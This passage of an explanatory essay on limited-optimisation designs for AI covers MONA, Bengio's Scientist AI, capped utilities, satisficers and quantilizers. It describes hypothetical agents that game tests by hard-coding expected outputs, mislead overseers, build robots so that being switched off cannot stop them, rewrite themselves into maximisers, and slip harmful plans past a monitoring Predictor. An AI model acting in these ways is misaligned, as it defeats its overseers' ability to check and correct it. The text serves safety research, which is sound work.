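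Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple learned models of approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence either way, because the runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat.

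Farquhar and colleagues also prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control its present state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not later states or rewards. This removes the reason to acquire resources now for use in later steps, unless the overseer approves of acquiring them. The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the present step. In the programming task, for example, it could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected output. MONA does not prevent this because it takes only one step. The designers have to make each step small enough to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a system much more capable than its judges.

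Removing an incentive also does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent may take the first steps of a harmful plan because they happen to look good in the short run, or it may have picked up aims from other parts of its training. The same caveat applies to the oracle designs, since Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an agent that maximises the reward they specify.

MONA also gives up some performance. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. Because of this lost performance, and because people could still catch most failures in the systems of the time, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend using MONA in 2025. They meant it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

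### Scientist AI: prediction without a stake

Bengio's Scientist AI goes further than these designs because it is meant not to be an agent at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. As a safeguard, the system can make its forecasts for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect, which closely resembles the counterfactual oracle.

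Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned the proposal into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The argument concerns one component, the Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Two requirements are meant to prevent the Predictor from having goals.

Language models learn by predicting what people write, so they may pick up human motives along with human knowledge. The designers would therefore relabel nearly every text in the training data as a record that somebody said something. "The Earth is accelerating upward" becomes "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward". The Predictor has to explain why the claim appeared, and it treats the claim's truth as a separate question. The paper sets out what the relabelling must achieve but gives no finished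 procedure.

The other requirement, consequence-invariance, is that the Predictor learns from a fixed set of data and that nothing that happens after people use its forecasts influences which version developers keep. They may not, for example, choose between two saved versions by checking which did better in use. They may add later events to a future Predictor's training data, but only as ordinary observations.

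Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the Predictor can forecast the effects of its own forecasts. It treats publication as one more event and estimates what would follow each possible announcement. For the bank, it would find that an announced 5% risk of failure would prove accurate, and so would an announced 99% risk. Ordinary code around the Predictor then chooses between them by a rule that people have written, so the preference for one outcome over another remains, but people can inspect it. This design answers much of the objection about relevance, since the forecast describes a world in which people read it.

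The central theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use, even with a safety check on its outputs, would cause a particular serious harm with a probability above a set threshold:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors can be sorted into groups whose members fit the training objective equally well. R is the highest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

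The algebra is simple, but the argument depends on R and C being small, and nobody has measured either. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger on many related questions in a coordinated way, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. They argue that C is modest because consequence-invariant training gives no signal favouring such coordination. A sceptic might suspect that planning towards goals is useful even for a system that only predicts, so training might produce it without rewarding the system for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would have to reveal itself in the system's stated explanations or keep making a pattern of errors that training penalises. They concede that some of what a network represents internally may never be expressed in words.

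No experiment has yet settled this. As of November 2026, the *Research* page of LawZero, the organisation where Bengio is developing Scientist AI, listed one experimental paper. That paper is on a different subject, whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. The case for Scientist AI is still almost entirely theoretical, whereas MONA has a modest experimental record.

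The design limits feedback from the world. It still optimises hard for agreement with the data, and its inventors see this as a benefit, because more computing power should bring the Predictor closer to the single best answer. But they don't expect people to stop at predictions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the Predictor as a supervisor for other systems. For instance, when an agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor estimates what would follow.

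An agent in that arrangement may search as hard as any maximiser. Suppose the Predictor flags 999 out of every 1,000 harmful plans. An agent that considers 10,000 harmful plans will find about ten that pass, and if those plans score well on the agent's own goal, it will choose one of them. Bengio and colleagues' proof does not cover the safety of agents built around the Predictor.

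## Is it enough to give the goal a ceiling?

The oracle designs and MONA change what counts towards an agent's reward, but the agent still tries to get as much of that reward as it can. Designers could instead decide how much success is enough. They might cap the utility function, so that no outcome scores above a chosen number, and let the agent maximise as usual. Or they might leave the utility function unchanged and build a satisficer, an agent that only needs to reach a set threshold. An agent with a capped utility function is still a maximiser, though people often confuse the two designs.

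The trading program from earlier shows how differently they can behave. Suppose its designers decide that a profit of 3 is enough. Under the cap, any profit above 3 counts as 3, while losses count in full.

| Option | Expected utility without a cap | Expected utility capped at 3 | Acceptable to a satisficer with a threshold of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy government bonds | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Buy a spread of shares | 4 | −0.2 | Yes |
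| Flood a small market | 17 | 1.7 | Yes |

The capped maximiser buys bonds, because a bigger profit no longer makes up for the risk of a loss. The satisficer might choose any of the three options. But the cap works here only because the bonds are certain to reach it. With a cap of 10, flooding the market would be worth 8 and the bonds still only 3.

A commenter on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) drew the same contrast with a more extreme gamble, a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The gamble yields ten paperclips on average, so a satisficer with a target of nine would accept it and almost certainly end up with none. An agent that maximises paperclips up to a limit of nine would see almost no value in the gamble and would make nine instead.

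### The last decimal place

A cap therefore makes long shots less attractive, but it doesn't give the agent a stopping point. In the Arbital encyclopedia article *Mild optimization*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The AI gains nothing from painting a second car for its own sake. But its expected utility is the probability that at least one car is pink, so it still prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance.

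Suppose each inspection of the paint halves the remaining chance of a mistake. If that chance starts at one in 1,000, ten inspections reduce it to about one in a million. An eleventh adds only about half a millionth of a unit of utility, but the utility function doesn't penalise extra inspections, so the AI inspects the car again. If there is always a slightly better plan that takes a little more energy, the AI will use all the energy it can get.

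MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an abridged transcript of a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky, applies this to a robot that has to fill a cauldron. The robot might build other robots in case somebody switches it off, because each extra robot makes a full cauldron slightly more likely.

Bostrom makes a similar argument about paperclips, which the philosopher John Danaher summarised for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. An AI told to make at least a million paperclips can never be certain that it has done so. It might keep making more, or build an enormous computer to look for obscure ways it could have failed. Adding an upper limit wouldn't remove the reason to keep checking. Danaher didn't know what to make of such far-fetched possibilities, and the argument requires an agent that will act on the tiniest difference in probability.

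Designers could try penalising the AI for effort. If each inspection reduced utility by 0.0001, the AI would stop after three. But they would need a way to measure effort or disruption, and the AI would work as hard at lowering that measure as at everything else. In his talk, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that cures cancer while minimising its effect on the world. It might make sure the patient dies anyway, so the death statistics stay the same.

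A deadline, like the one proposed for oracles, would at least end the inspections. Until then, the AI would still have reason to use everything it could reach.

Another of Armstrong's commenters suggested that an agent with a modest target might not try to take over the world, because people would resist and might win. Asking for a pot of paint could be more likely to succeed. This restraint depends on people being able to resist, so it would be weakest with the most capable systems.

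### Armstrong's argument against satisficers

A satisficer doesn't have to keep raising its expected utility once it has reached its target. In Armstrong's example, its utility is the number of paperclips and its target is an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it doesn't need to count them again.

Armstrong objected that a satisficer able to rewrite itself has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to become a maximiser. His argument rests on an inequality:

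E(U | an agent maximises U) ≥ E(U | an agent satisfices U)

The maximiser and the satisficer are compared by the expected value of the same utility function, U. The maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, while the satisficer sometimes takes one with a lower expected utility. The maximiser should therefore do at least as well, except where others would punish the agent for being a maximiser.

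A satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching its threshold could carry out the plan itself, or it could turn itself into a maximiser and leave the work to that. If rewriting itself is simple, the second option may be easier. Armstrong concluded that unless designers find an extremely good way to ban this kind of self-rewriting, they should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

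The inequality shows only that becoming a maximiser is good enough whenever staying a satisficer is, which is less than the title of his post suggests. A satisficer gives no weight to utility above its threshold, so doing better than the threshold is no reason to change. It also doesn't prefer the easier route unless its designers have given it that preference. It has a positive reason to become a maximiser only if staying a satisficer would leave it below the threshold.

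### Sally and the game show

A commenter called BruceyB came up with such a case. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is about to appear on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10.

| Sally's choice before the toss | If she loses | If she wins | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
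| Stay a satisficer | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Become a maximiser | 8 | 10 | 9 |

As a satisficer, Sally would accept the 9 because it meets her target. Before the toss, though, she can see that doing so gives her an expected 8.5, which falls short. Becoming a maximiser raises her expected value to exactly 9, which is enough, so she rewrites herself as one. This happens because her rule judges each choice separately. A 9 is good enough when it is offered, but she needed 10 at that point to make up for the risk of getting only 8.

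Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a complete plan before the show and sticking to it. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless. But the only plan that reaches her target is to refuse the first prize, which is also what a maximiser would do. Armstrong added the example to his post and concluded from it that such satisficers would often act like maximisers anyway.

How often this happens depends on the target. In this game the best possible expected result is 9, so a target of 9 rules out every plan except the best one. With a target of 8, Sally could expect 8.5 as a satisficer and would have no reason to change. Designers could avoid cases like hers by setting the target well below the best available result, if they knew roughly what that result was.

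When a commenter asked why a satisficer that was already doing well enough would change, Armstrong replied that if it were always satisfied, it would never get anything done. This reply seems to assume that a satisficer content with its way of making decisions has nothing left to do. But it may expect to reach its threshold because it is about to paint the car.

Other commenters thought the result depended on Armstrong's definition. If Sally maximised a utility function capped at 9, prizes of 9 and 10 would be worth the same to her, and she would gain nothing by changing. One critic said an agent's preferences should already include being satisfied, and compared putting the limit outside them to calling a man honest when he cares only about money and can suspend the law whenever he likes. Armstrong agreed that the remaining dispute was about words, since agents of the kind he had defined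 tend to become maximisers and capped agents are maximisers already. The capped definition therefore removes Sally's reason to change, but it also brings back the problem of endless inspections.

Armstrong also considered an agent with several targets. If it must reach N₁ on one measure and N₂ on another, designers can combine the targets into a single utility function, min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂), with a threshold of 0, and his argument applies as before. The commenter who had raised the idea replied that it would be harder for an agent with hundreds of targets to neglect something people care about. That may be true, but the protection would come from the more complete goal, so a maximiser with the same goal would also be protected.

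### Consistency without stability

A satisficer may also build a maximiser when it has no need to, because nothing in its rule forbids it. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* uses satisficers to distinguish two properties. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve of building another agent that decides the same way, and reflectively stable if it would build only agents that decide that way. According to Yudkowsky, a satisficer is consistent but not stable, because it will accept either another satisficer or a maximiser as its successor, as long as the result reaches its threshold.

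In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong goes further and says that satisficers aren't even reflectively consistent, because in some situations they would prefer to become maximisers. Sally is in such a situation, since she would miss her target if she stayed a satisficer. Yudkowsky's account fits easier cases, in which another satisficer would do well enough. In both kinds of case, the designers can't rely on the agent to stay restrained.

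However, a stable agent isn't necessarily safe. An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips is stable in that respect, because it will build only successors with the same goal. Designers who want a limit to last need a limited agent that is also stable, and Arbital describes Taylor's quantilizer as possible progress towards one.

Preventing a satisficer from editing its own code wouldn't be enough. It might build a separate maximiser, or a machine that copies itself and makes paperclips, and either could keep running after the satisficer had reached its target and stopped. People similarly build machines to do jobs they are tired of. Yudkowsky points out that maximising can also enter in small ways, because at many steps in its reasoning an AI could take the top-ranked solution as easily as a random good one.

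### Which acceptable option will it choose?

Even a satisficer that never builds another agent has to choose among the options that reach its threshold, and its rule doesn't determine which one. A maximiser faces this problem only when two options tie for first place, which is rare, but a satisficer may have millions of acceptable options. If its threshold is a 0.95 chance of a pink car, a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also passes, however extreme it is. Bostrom likewise warned that an AI asked for a 95% chance of success might not choose a method that people would consider natural.

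In *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), Armstrong observed that many people picture a satisficer as an agent that makes the least effort needed to reach its goal and disturbs the world as little as possible. The definition requires neither, so designers who want these properties have to add them. A commenter proposed doing this by setting the order in which the agent considers its options. An agent that had to make a room darker would consider drawing the curtains first, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that it would almost certainly never get to that option.

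This is close to how Simon's house seller behaves, taking the first good offer. If the ordering were right, the threshold would work as people expect. But someone has to rank every option by effort and side effects, including options nobody has thought of. The commenter saw that the agent would then be solving another optimisation problem, finding the least disruptive plan that is good enough. Another participant noted that if making ten paperclips and killing everyone takes hardly more effort than just making ten paperclips, the order of the search may determine which plan the agent chooses.

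In *Creating a satisficer*, Armstrong (2015) tried to keep side effects small without listing them. He wanted an agent that would be little help to anyone trying to maximise its goal and little obstacle to anyone trying to minimise it. In his design, one AI, the creator, builds the satisficer, and another, the checker, can veto it. The creator is designed to increase the task goal, u, and decrease some other quantity, v. The checker is designed mainly to increase v. If the satisficer would raise v noticeably, the creator has reason not to build it, and if it would lower v noticeably, the checker will block it. The creator doesn't know what v is when it designs the satisficer, so it has to design one that leaves almost everything roughly as it was.

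A critic, posting as jessicata, doubted that this would protect what people value. If none of the possible versions of v resembled human values, the satisficer might destroy what people value without changing the expected amount of any v. Armstrong answered that harming people on a large scale would weaken human opposition, which would make v easier to maximise and so change its expected amount. The critic replied that the changes could cancel out. If the expected amount of v is 50, a plan with an even chance of raising it to 100 or reducing it to 0 leaves the expectation at 50, although either result might transform the world. A satisficer could exploit this by handing the future to an agent chosen at random, with the odds set so that every expectation stayed about the same.

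### An upper bound as well as a lower one

Any satisficer with only a minimum has to accept the best plan if it accepts anything, because the best plan is never below the threshold. In 2017 Armstrong described an agent without this feature, the doubly bounded satisficer. It has a utility function U and two bounds, q and r, and it chooses its actions so that

q ≤ E(U) ≤ r

If maximising U would give an expected utility above r, the agent won't turn itself into a U-maximiser, because that would break its rule. It won't become a U-minimiser either if that would take it below q. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong generalised this to agents that maximise some function of E(U) that rises in places and falls in others. An ordinary satisficer's function jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and never falls, so more expected utility never lowers a plan's score.

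Armstrong illustrates the design with an agent that sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and chooses one as its utility. Picking at random gives an average of 1/2, and always taking the larger gives 2/3. The agent can pick at random if the bounds lie close to 1/2, but it has to maximise if they lie close to 2/3. The design therefore avoids maximising only when its upper bound is below the best available result.

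The agent can also behave in ways that no maximiser would. It might take the larger number when both are above 1/2 and otherwise pick at random. This policy averages 25/48, slightly above 1/2. (Armstrong's post gives 19/48, which must be a slip, because taking the larger number some of the time can't reduce the average below 1/2.) The agent then prefers 0.9 to 0.6 but is indifferent between either of them and 0.3, so no utility function over the numbers fits its choices.

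The agent may even need circular preferences. Suppose it must keep its expected utility between 4 and 6. It has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, and one will be removed at random before it chooses. If it always takes the higher value, it averages about 8.3, and if it always takes the lower, about 1.7. But if it prefers 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 0, it averages exactly 5. Omohundro expected self-improving AIs to remove circular preferences, but here they help the agent meet its goal. The agent could also average 5 by taking the middle action whenever it is available and otherwise picking at random.

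Such an agent may sometimes do better by staying ignorant. If it wants to keep its confidence in some claim between 40% and 60%, and a videotape would show whether the claim is true, it has reason not to watch the tape. Armstrong had found a similar problem with ordinary satisficers. A satisficer that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold can blind itself or switch itself off once it gets there, because it then can't learn anything that would lower its expected utility.

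Armstrong called the doubly bounded satisficer "not useful for anything directly", but it is a counterexample to the idea that every agent able to modify itself becomes a maximiser. He expected agents like it to be highly unstable, usually rewriting themselves into something else very quickly. Not becoming a U-maximiser is a much weaker property than reflective stability. When there is no uncertainty, for example, the agent could turn itself into a maximiser of a new utility function that equals 1 when U falls between the bounds and 0 otherwise. If some uncertainty then appeared, this maximiser would have the pink-car problem, because it could always try to make U slightly more certain to fall between the bounds.

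A more immediate problem is that the agent can mix an extreme plan with a useless one. Suppose the trading program must keep its expected profit between 3.5 and 4.5. Buying shares is worth 4, which is within the bounds. Flooding the market is worth 17, so the upper bound rules out doing it with certainty. But the program could flood the market with a probability of one in four and otherwise do nothing, for an expected profit of 17 ÷ 4 = 4.25, which is also within the bounds.

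A reader suggested limiting the variance of the result as well as its average. This would exclude some of these gambles, but a tight limit might also give the agent a reason to control its surroundings to prevent surprises. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* later took up the idea of making an expected result meet a given target, and added rules for choosing among the ways to meet it. Armstrong's version had no such rules, and after discussing the mixed plans with a commenter, he conceded that it "isn't really any better" than an ordinary satisficer.

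## What is a quantilizer, and what does it guarantee?

A satisficer's threshold can never rule out the highest-scoring plan, however extreme it is. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, the critic who posted as jessicata in the discussion of Armstrong's satisficer, proposed the quantilizer as an alternative. It ranks actions by score, as a maximiser does, but then picks one at random from the top-scoring part of a trusted range. It may still pick the extreme plan, but Taylor proved a limit on how much likelier that is than if it drew from the whole range.

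Taylor's paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, appeared in *AI, Ethics, and Society*, the proceedings of a 2016 workshop held by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. MIRI presented the idea as a formal version of satisficing. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design engineers could build, and most of its appeal does come from its theorems.

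### How a quantilizer chooses

The designers supply a proxy U, which scores actions, and a base distribution γ (gamma), which is a probability distribution over actions that they regard as acceptably safe. For example, γ might give each action the probability that a human in the same position would take it. They also choose a fraction q, greater than 0 and no greater than 1. The agent then:

1. ranks the possible actions by expected proxy utility;
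2. works down the ranking until the actions it has covered have a total base probability of q;
3. discards everything below that point;
4. draws one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

The top fraction is a share of probability, however many actions it contains. Suppose careful human traders buy government bonds 60% of the time, buy a spread of shares 39.9% of the time and flood a small market 0.1% of the time. With q = 0.1, the trading program keeps the most profitable tenth of what these traders do. Flooding the market takes up 0.1 percentage points of that tenth, and buying shares fills the other 9.9. The program therefore floods the market 1% of the time, buys shares 99% of the time and never buys bonds.

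Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the rule out formally. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then

- Q(a) = γ(a) / q for actions above the cut-off;
- Q(a) = the probability left over, for the action at the cut-off;
- Q(a) = 0 for actions below the cut-off.

In the example, buying shares is the action at the cut-off. If several actions tie there, Carey, following Taylor, lets the designers order them however they like, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the leftover probability among them in proportion to γ. The guarantee below holds with either method.

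When q = 1, the agent discards nothing and imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks, it behaves more and more like a maximiser. Once q falls to 0.001, the trading program floods the market every time. But even with a tiny q, the agent never takes an action that has zero probability under γ, because zero divided by q is still zero. If γ gives no probability to hacking the stock exchange, for example, no quantilizer built on γ will do it.

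The cut-off also adjusts to the available options, unlike a satisficer's threshold. A threshold of 20 would leave the trading program with no acceptable option, but a quantilizer could still choose from the top tenth.

In tasks with many steps, Carey treats a complete policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, as one action. To obtain γ, Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) suggests training a generative model on human behaviour and prompting it with the task. The designers could then draw about 1/q outputs from the model and keep the best, a shortcut known as best-of-N sampling.

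### The bound on hidden costs

Let c(a) be the harm an action a does that the proxy U doesn't count, so the action's true value is U(a) − c(a). The designers don't know c, but they assume it is never negative, which means the proxy may overrate an action but never underrates it. They also assume that the expected value of c under the base distribution is at most some tolerable amount k.

Carey defends the second assumption by comparing the designers to a teacher. A good teacher who leaves a requirement out of the instructions has to demonstrate it. People who forget to write "don't crash the market" into a trading program's goal can still supply examples from traders who very rarely crash markets. The assumption concerns only the average, so γ may include terrible actions if they are rare enough.

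The proof takes two steps. First, no action is more than 1/q times likelier under the quantilizer than under the base distribution:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Above the cut-off the two sides are equal. At the cut-off the leftover probability can't be more than γ(a)/q, and below it Q(a) is zero. Second, multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all the actions. Because c(a) is never negative, multiplying by it cannot reverse the inequality, so

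Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a) ≤ k / q

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has an expected hidden cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

The proof does not depend on what the harm is or which actions cause it, so designers can rely on the bound even for harms nobody has thought of, provided the base distribution seldom causes them. The proof also does not depend on why the proxy overrates an action. Carey notes that Mishra and colleagues independently arrived at the same method in 2017 for a planning system that had the right goal but made errors when predicting outcomes with a learned model of its environment.

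Suppose there are 100 actions, each with a base probability of 1%, and the average hidden cost is 10. The result depends on how that cost is distributed across the actions.

| Where the hidden cost lies | Imitation (q = 1) | Quantilizer (q = 0.1) | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 on the top-scoring action | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 on each of the ten top-scoring actions | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 on every action | 10 | 10 | 10 |
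| 1,000 on the lowest-scoring action | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the quantilizer takes the dangerous action one time in ten, so its expected cost is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. This meets the bound exactly, and no arrangement of the costs can make the quantilizer's result worse. In the bottom row, both the quantilizer and the maximiser do better than the humans they learned from, because the harmful action also scores poorly on the proxy.

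The difference grows with the number of options. With a million equally likely actions and the same average cost of 10, the top-scoring action could have a cost of 10 million, and the maximiser would incur all of it. The 0.1-quantilizer would choose at random from the top 100,000 actions, and its expected cost would still be at most 100. It is valuable that this guarantee doesn't depend on the number of options, because a more capable agent can usually think of more of them.

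The same reasoning applies to the problem with satisficers, which is that they may build a maximiser simply because doing so is good enough. Let c(a) be 1 for any action that creates a maximiser or turns the agent into one, and 0 for everything else. If people in the agent's position would do this one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer will do it at most one time in 100,000. MIRI's summary is that maximising may be an effective way to satisfice but is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize. Arbital treats this as the key idea in Taylor's proposal. How much protection it gives in practice depends on the people whose behaviour forms the base distribution, and it would give less if they were traders who already hand their decisions to optimising software.

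Carey also extends the bound to cases where the proxy sometimes underrates an action, as long as no hidden benefit is larger than some amount b. The expected hidden cost is then at most

k/q + (1/q − 1) × b

Suppose that in the example with 100 actions, the top one has a hidden cost of 1,495 and each of the others has a hidden benefit of 5. The average hidden cost under the base distribution is still 10, because the benefits offset part of the harm. The 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is 0.1 × 1,495 − 0.9 × 5 = 145, which equals the upper bound given by the formula. Without a limit on hidden benefits, no such bound exists.

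### Placing the costs where they hurt most

Arbital describes the quantilizer in another way, as an agent that maximises expected utility while an adversary tries to spoil its plans. The adversary can make some outcomes as bad as it likes, but its overall power to do so is limited.

In terms of Taylor's bound, the designers first announce the agent's policy S, which gives each action a probability S(a). The adversary then decides which actions will carry hidden costs, and the average cost under γ must not exceed k. Adding a harm of size h to an action uses up γ(a) × h of the budget and raises the agent's expected cost by S(a) × h. Each unit of budget therefore does damage equal to

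S(a) / γ(a)

This is the density ratio, or how many times more likely an action is under the agent's policy than under the base distribution. The adversary does the most harm by assigning all the cost it is allowed to the action with the highest density ratio, so the worst-case expected cost is k times that ratio.

A maximiser puts all its probability on one action. If that action had a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution, the adversary can cause a million times the average harm by concentrating the harm there. A 0.1-quantilizer makes every action above the cut-off exactly 10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the adversary causes the same expected harm whether it makes one of those actions very harmful or many of them slightly harmful.

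Actions with a base probability of zero are even worse, because the adversary can give them any hidden cost without raising the expected cost under the base distribution. Carey's restatement of Taylor's theorem shows that if an agent has any chance of taking such an action, its expected hidden cost has no limit.

The assumption that an adversary has planted hidden harms among the agent's best-scoring options is a worst case, since usually no such adversary exists. It is still somewhat realistic because, by Goodhart's law, an intensive search tends to favour overrated actions, so the harm often lies near the top of the ranking, where an adversary would have put it. If hidden harms were unrelated to scores, the maximiser's choice would on average be no more harmful than any other, and a quantilizer would score lower without being any safer.

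Arbital draws out a consequence for behaviour. An agent facing such an adversary does badly if it steers towards one very good outcome that was improbable to begin with, since the adversary can ruin exactly that outcome. It does better to aim at a range of fairly good ones. A quantilizer would therefore avoid narrowing down the future too far, even when a narrower future looked much better by its own score. (Arbital's version compares outcomes with what would happen if the AI did nothing, whereas Taylor's example of a base distribution is a human's actions.)

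### Why no other rule does better

Many policies have a low density ratio, which keeps hidden costs down. Under Taylor's optimality theorem, if no action may be more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ, no policy has a higher expected proxy utility than the q-quantilizer.

To see why, consider how to distribute a total probability of one when each action a can receive at most γ(a)/q. The expected score is highest if the best action gets its maximum, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what the quantilizer does. Any other policy either gives a better action less than its maximum while using a worse one, in which case moving probability to the better action would raise the expected score, or differs from the quantilizer only in how it divides probability among actions with equal scores.

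A quantilizer can score much higher than other policies that meet the same limit. Suppose the 100 equally likely actions score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and the designers allow a density ratio of at most 10. An agent could imitate the human most of the time and occasionally choose the best action. To stay within the limit, it can deliberately choose the best action only one time in eleven, which gives it an expected score of 55. The 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top ten actions and averages 95.5, with the same worst-case hidden harm. Imitation alone averages 50.5 and the maximiser scores 100, so the quantilizer achieves about 91% of the maximiser's improvement over imitation with a tenth of the maximiser's worst-case harm.

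The even spread of scores in that example favours the quantilizer. If one action scored 10,000 and the rest scored almost nothing, a 0.1-quantilizer would average about a tenth of the maximiser's score.

Combining the theorem with the adversary's best plan gives a stronger result, which Carey also states. For any policy, some quantilizer guarantees at least as much true value. If the policy's highest density ratio is 40, for example, a quantilizer with q = 1/40 has a worst-case hidden cost no higher than the policy's and a proxy score at least as good. This result depends on the assumptions about c, and it concerns what the designers can guarantee. Someone who knew more about the likely harms could do better by avoiding them.

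### Penalising unusual actions

A simpler method would seem to be to let the agent maximise, but subtract something for doing what a human would be unlikely to do. The agent would take the action with the highest value of

U(a) + λ log γ(a)

The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the formula penalises rare actions more, and λ (lambda) sets how much more. Carey knew of several published algorithms that used a similar weighted sum to combine reinforcement learning with imitation, though their inventors hadn't designed them to cope with errors in the goal.

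This method fails in the example with 100 equally likely actions. Every action gets the same penalty, however large λ is, so the ranking doesn't change. The agent takes the top-scoring action every time and incurs the full 1,000.

The penalty can work when there are only a few common actions. Suppose the trading program loses 10 points for each factor of ten by which an action's probability falls below 1. Flooding the market then scores 17 − 30 = −13, shares score about 0 and bonds about 0.8, so the program buys bonds. If it loses only 1 point for each factor of ten, flooding the market scores 14, well above the other actions, so the program does that instead. In both cases it always picks the same action. This is harmless with bonds because they are common enough that always buying them gives a density ratio of only 1.7.

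But in most interesting choices, every single option has a very low probability. An agent that writes a page of text has so many possible pages that even the most ordinary one is extremely improbable, and always choosing it would produce an enormous density ratio. In a continuous setting, such as choosing the exact angle of a robot's arm, each precise choice typically has a probability of zero, and Carey points out that any rule which always picks one then has no guarantee at all. The randomness in a quantilizer protects against a hidden cost attached to one particular action.

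Designers can keep some randomness by applying the penalty to the policy as a whole. The usual choice is the KL divergence, an average measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL = Σ S(a) log( S(a) / γ(a) )

An agent that maximises expected utility minus λ times the KL divergence from γ will choose each action with a probability proportional to γ(a) × exp(U(a)/λ). It therefore gives some probability to every action that γ allows. But the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so it can be low even when the ratio for one action is extremely high.

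For example, suppose a policy matches the base distribution except that it raises the probability of one action from one in a million to 1%. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is only about 0.08, compared with 0.69 for a 0.5-quantilizer. Yet the density ratio of that action is 10,000, so the policy's worst-case hidden cost is 10,000 times the base distribution's, while the quantilizer's is only twice. An agent that can find an action with a high enough score will have reason to make such a change.

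### How large should q be?

The bound leaves the choice of q to the designers. Suppose, as before, that flooding the market has an expected hidden cost of 100 and the other two options have none. With the human traders' habits as the base distribution, the results are:

| q | Chance of flooding the market | Expected profit | Expected hidden cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.41 | 0.1 | 3.31 |
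| 0.4 | 0.25% | 4.03 | 0.25 | 3.78 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 4.13 | 1 | 3.13 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 5.30 | 10 | −4.70 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 17 | 100 | −83 |

The best value of q is 0.4. At that value the program buys no bonds and almost always buys shares, so it does better than the average trader. A smaller q raises the profit further, but only because the program floods the market more often. Quantilizing is worthwhile here because buying shares is fairly common among the traders and does clearly better than their average action. If shares earned no more than bonds, the program would do best to copy the traders exactly.

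The designers can't see the last two columns because they don't know the hidden costs, but they can calculate a guaranteed minimum for the true value, which is the quantilizer's expected proxy utility minus k/q. If they are confident that the traders' average hidden cost is at most 0.1, this minimum is also highest at q = 0.4. If they can only be confident that the average is at most 1, the minimum is highest at q = 1, and they should imitate the traders. If even the highest minimum is worse than the result of leaving the program off, the guarantee gives them no reason to run it.

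A very small q is rarely worth the added risk. When proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the top 10% of actions average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1% about 2.67 and the top 0.1% about 3.37. Each step adds less than one standard deviation to the average score but multiplies the worst-case hidden harm by ten.

Jermyn points out that quantilizing by sampling also multiplies the computation needed, since each action takes about 1/q draws, and that the selection gained is small when measured in bits. With q = 0.001, the agent needs about 1,000 draws per action and gets about ten bits of selection, enough to single out one candidate in 1,000. Jermyn suspects that developers would get more capability for the same money by training a larger model for longer.

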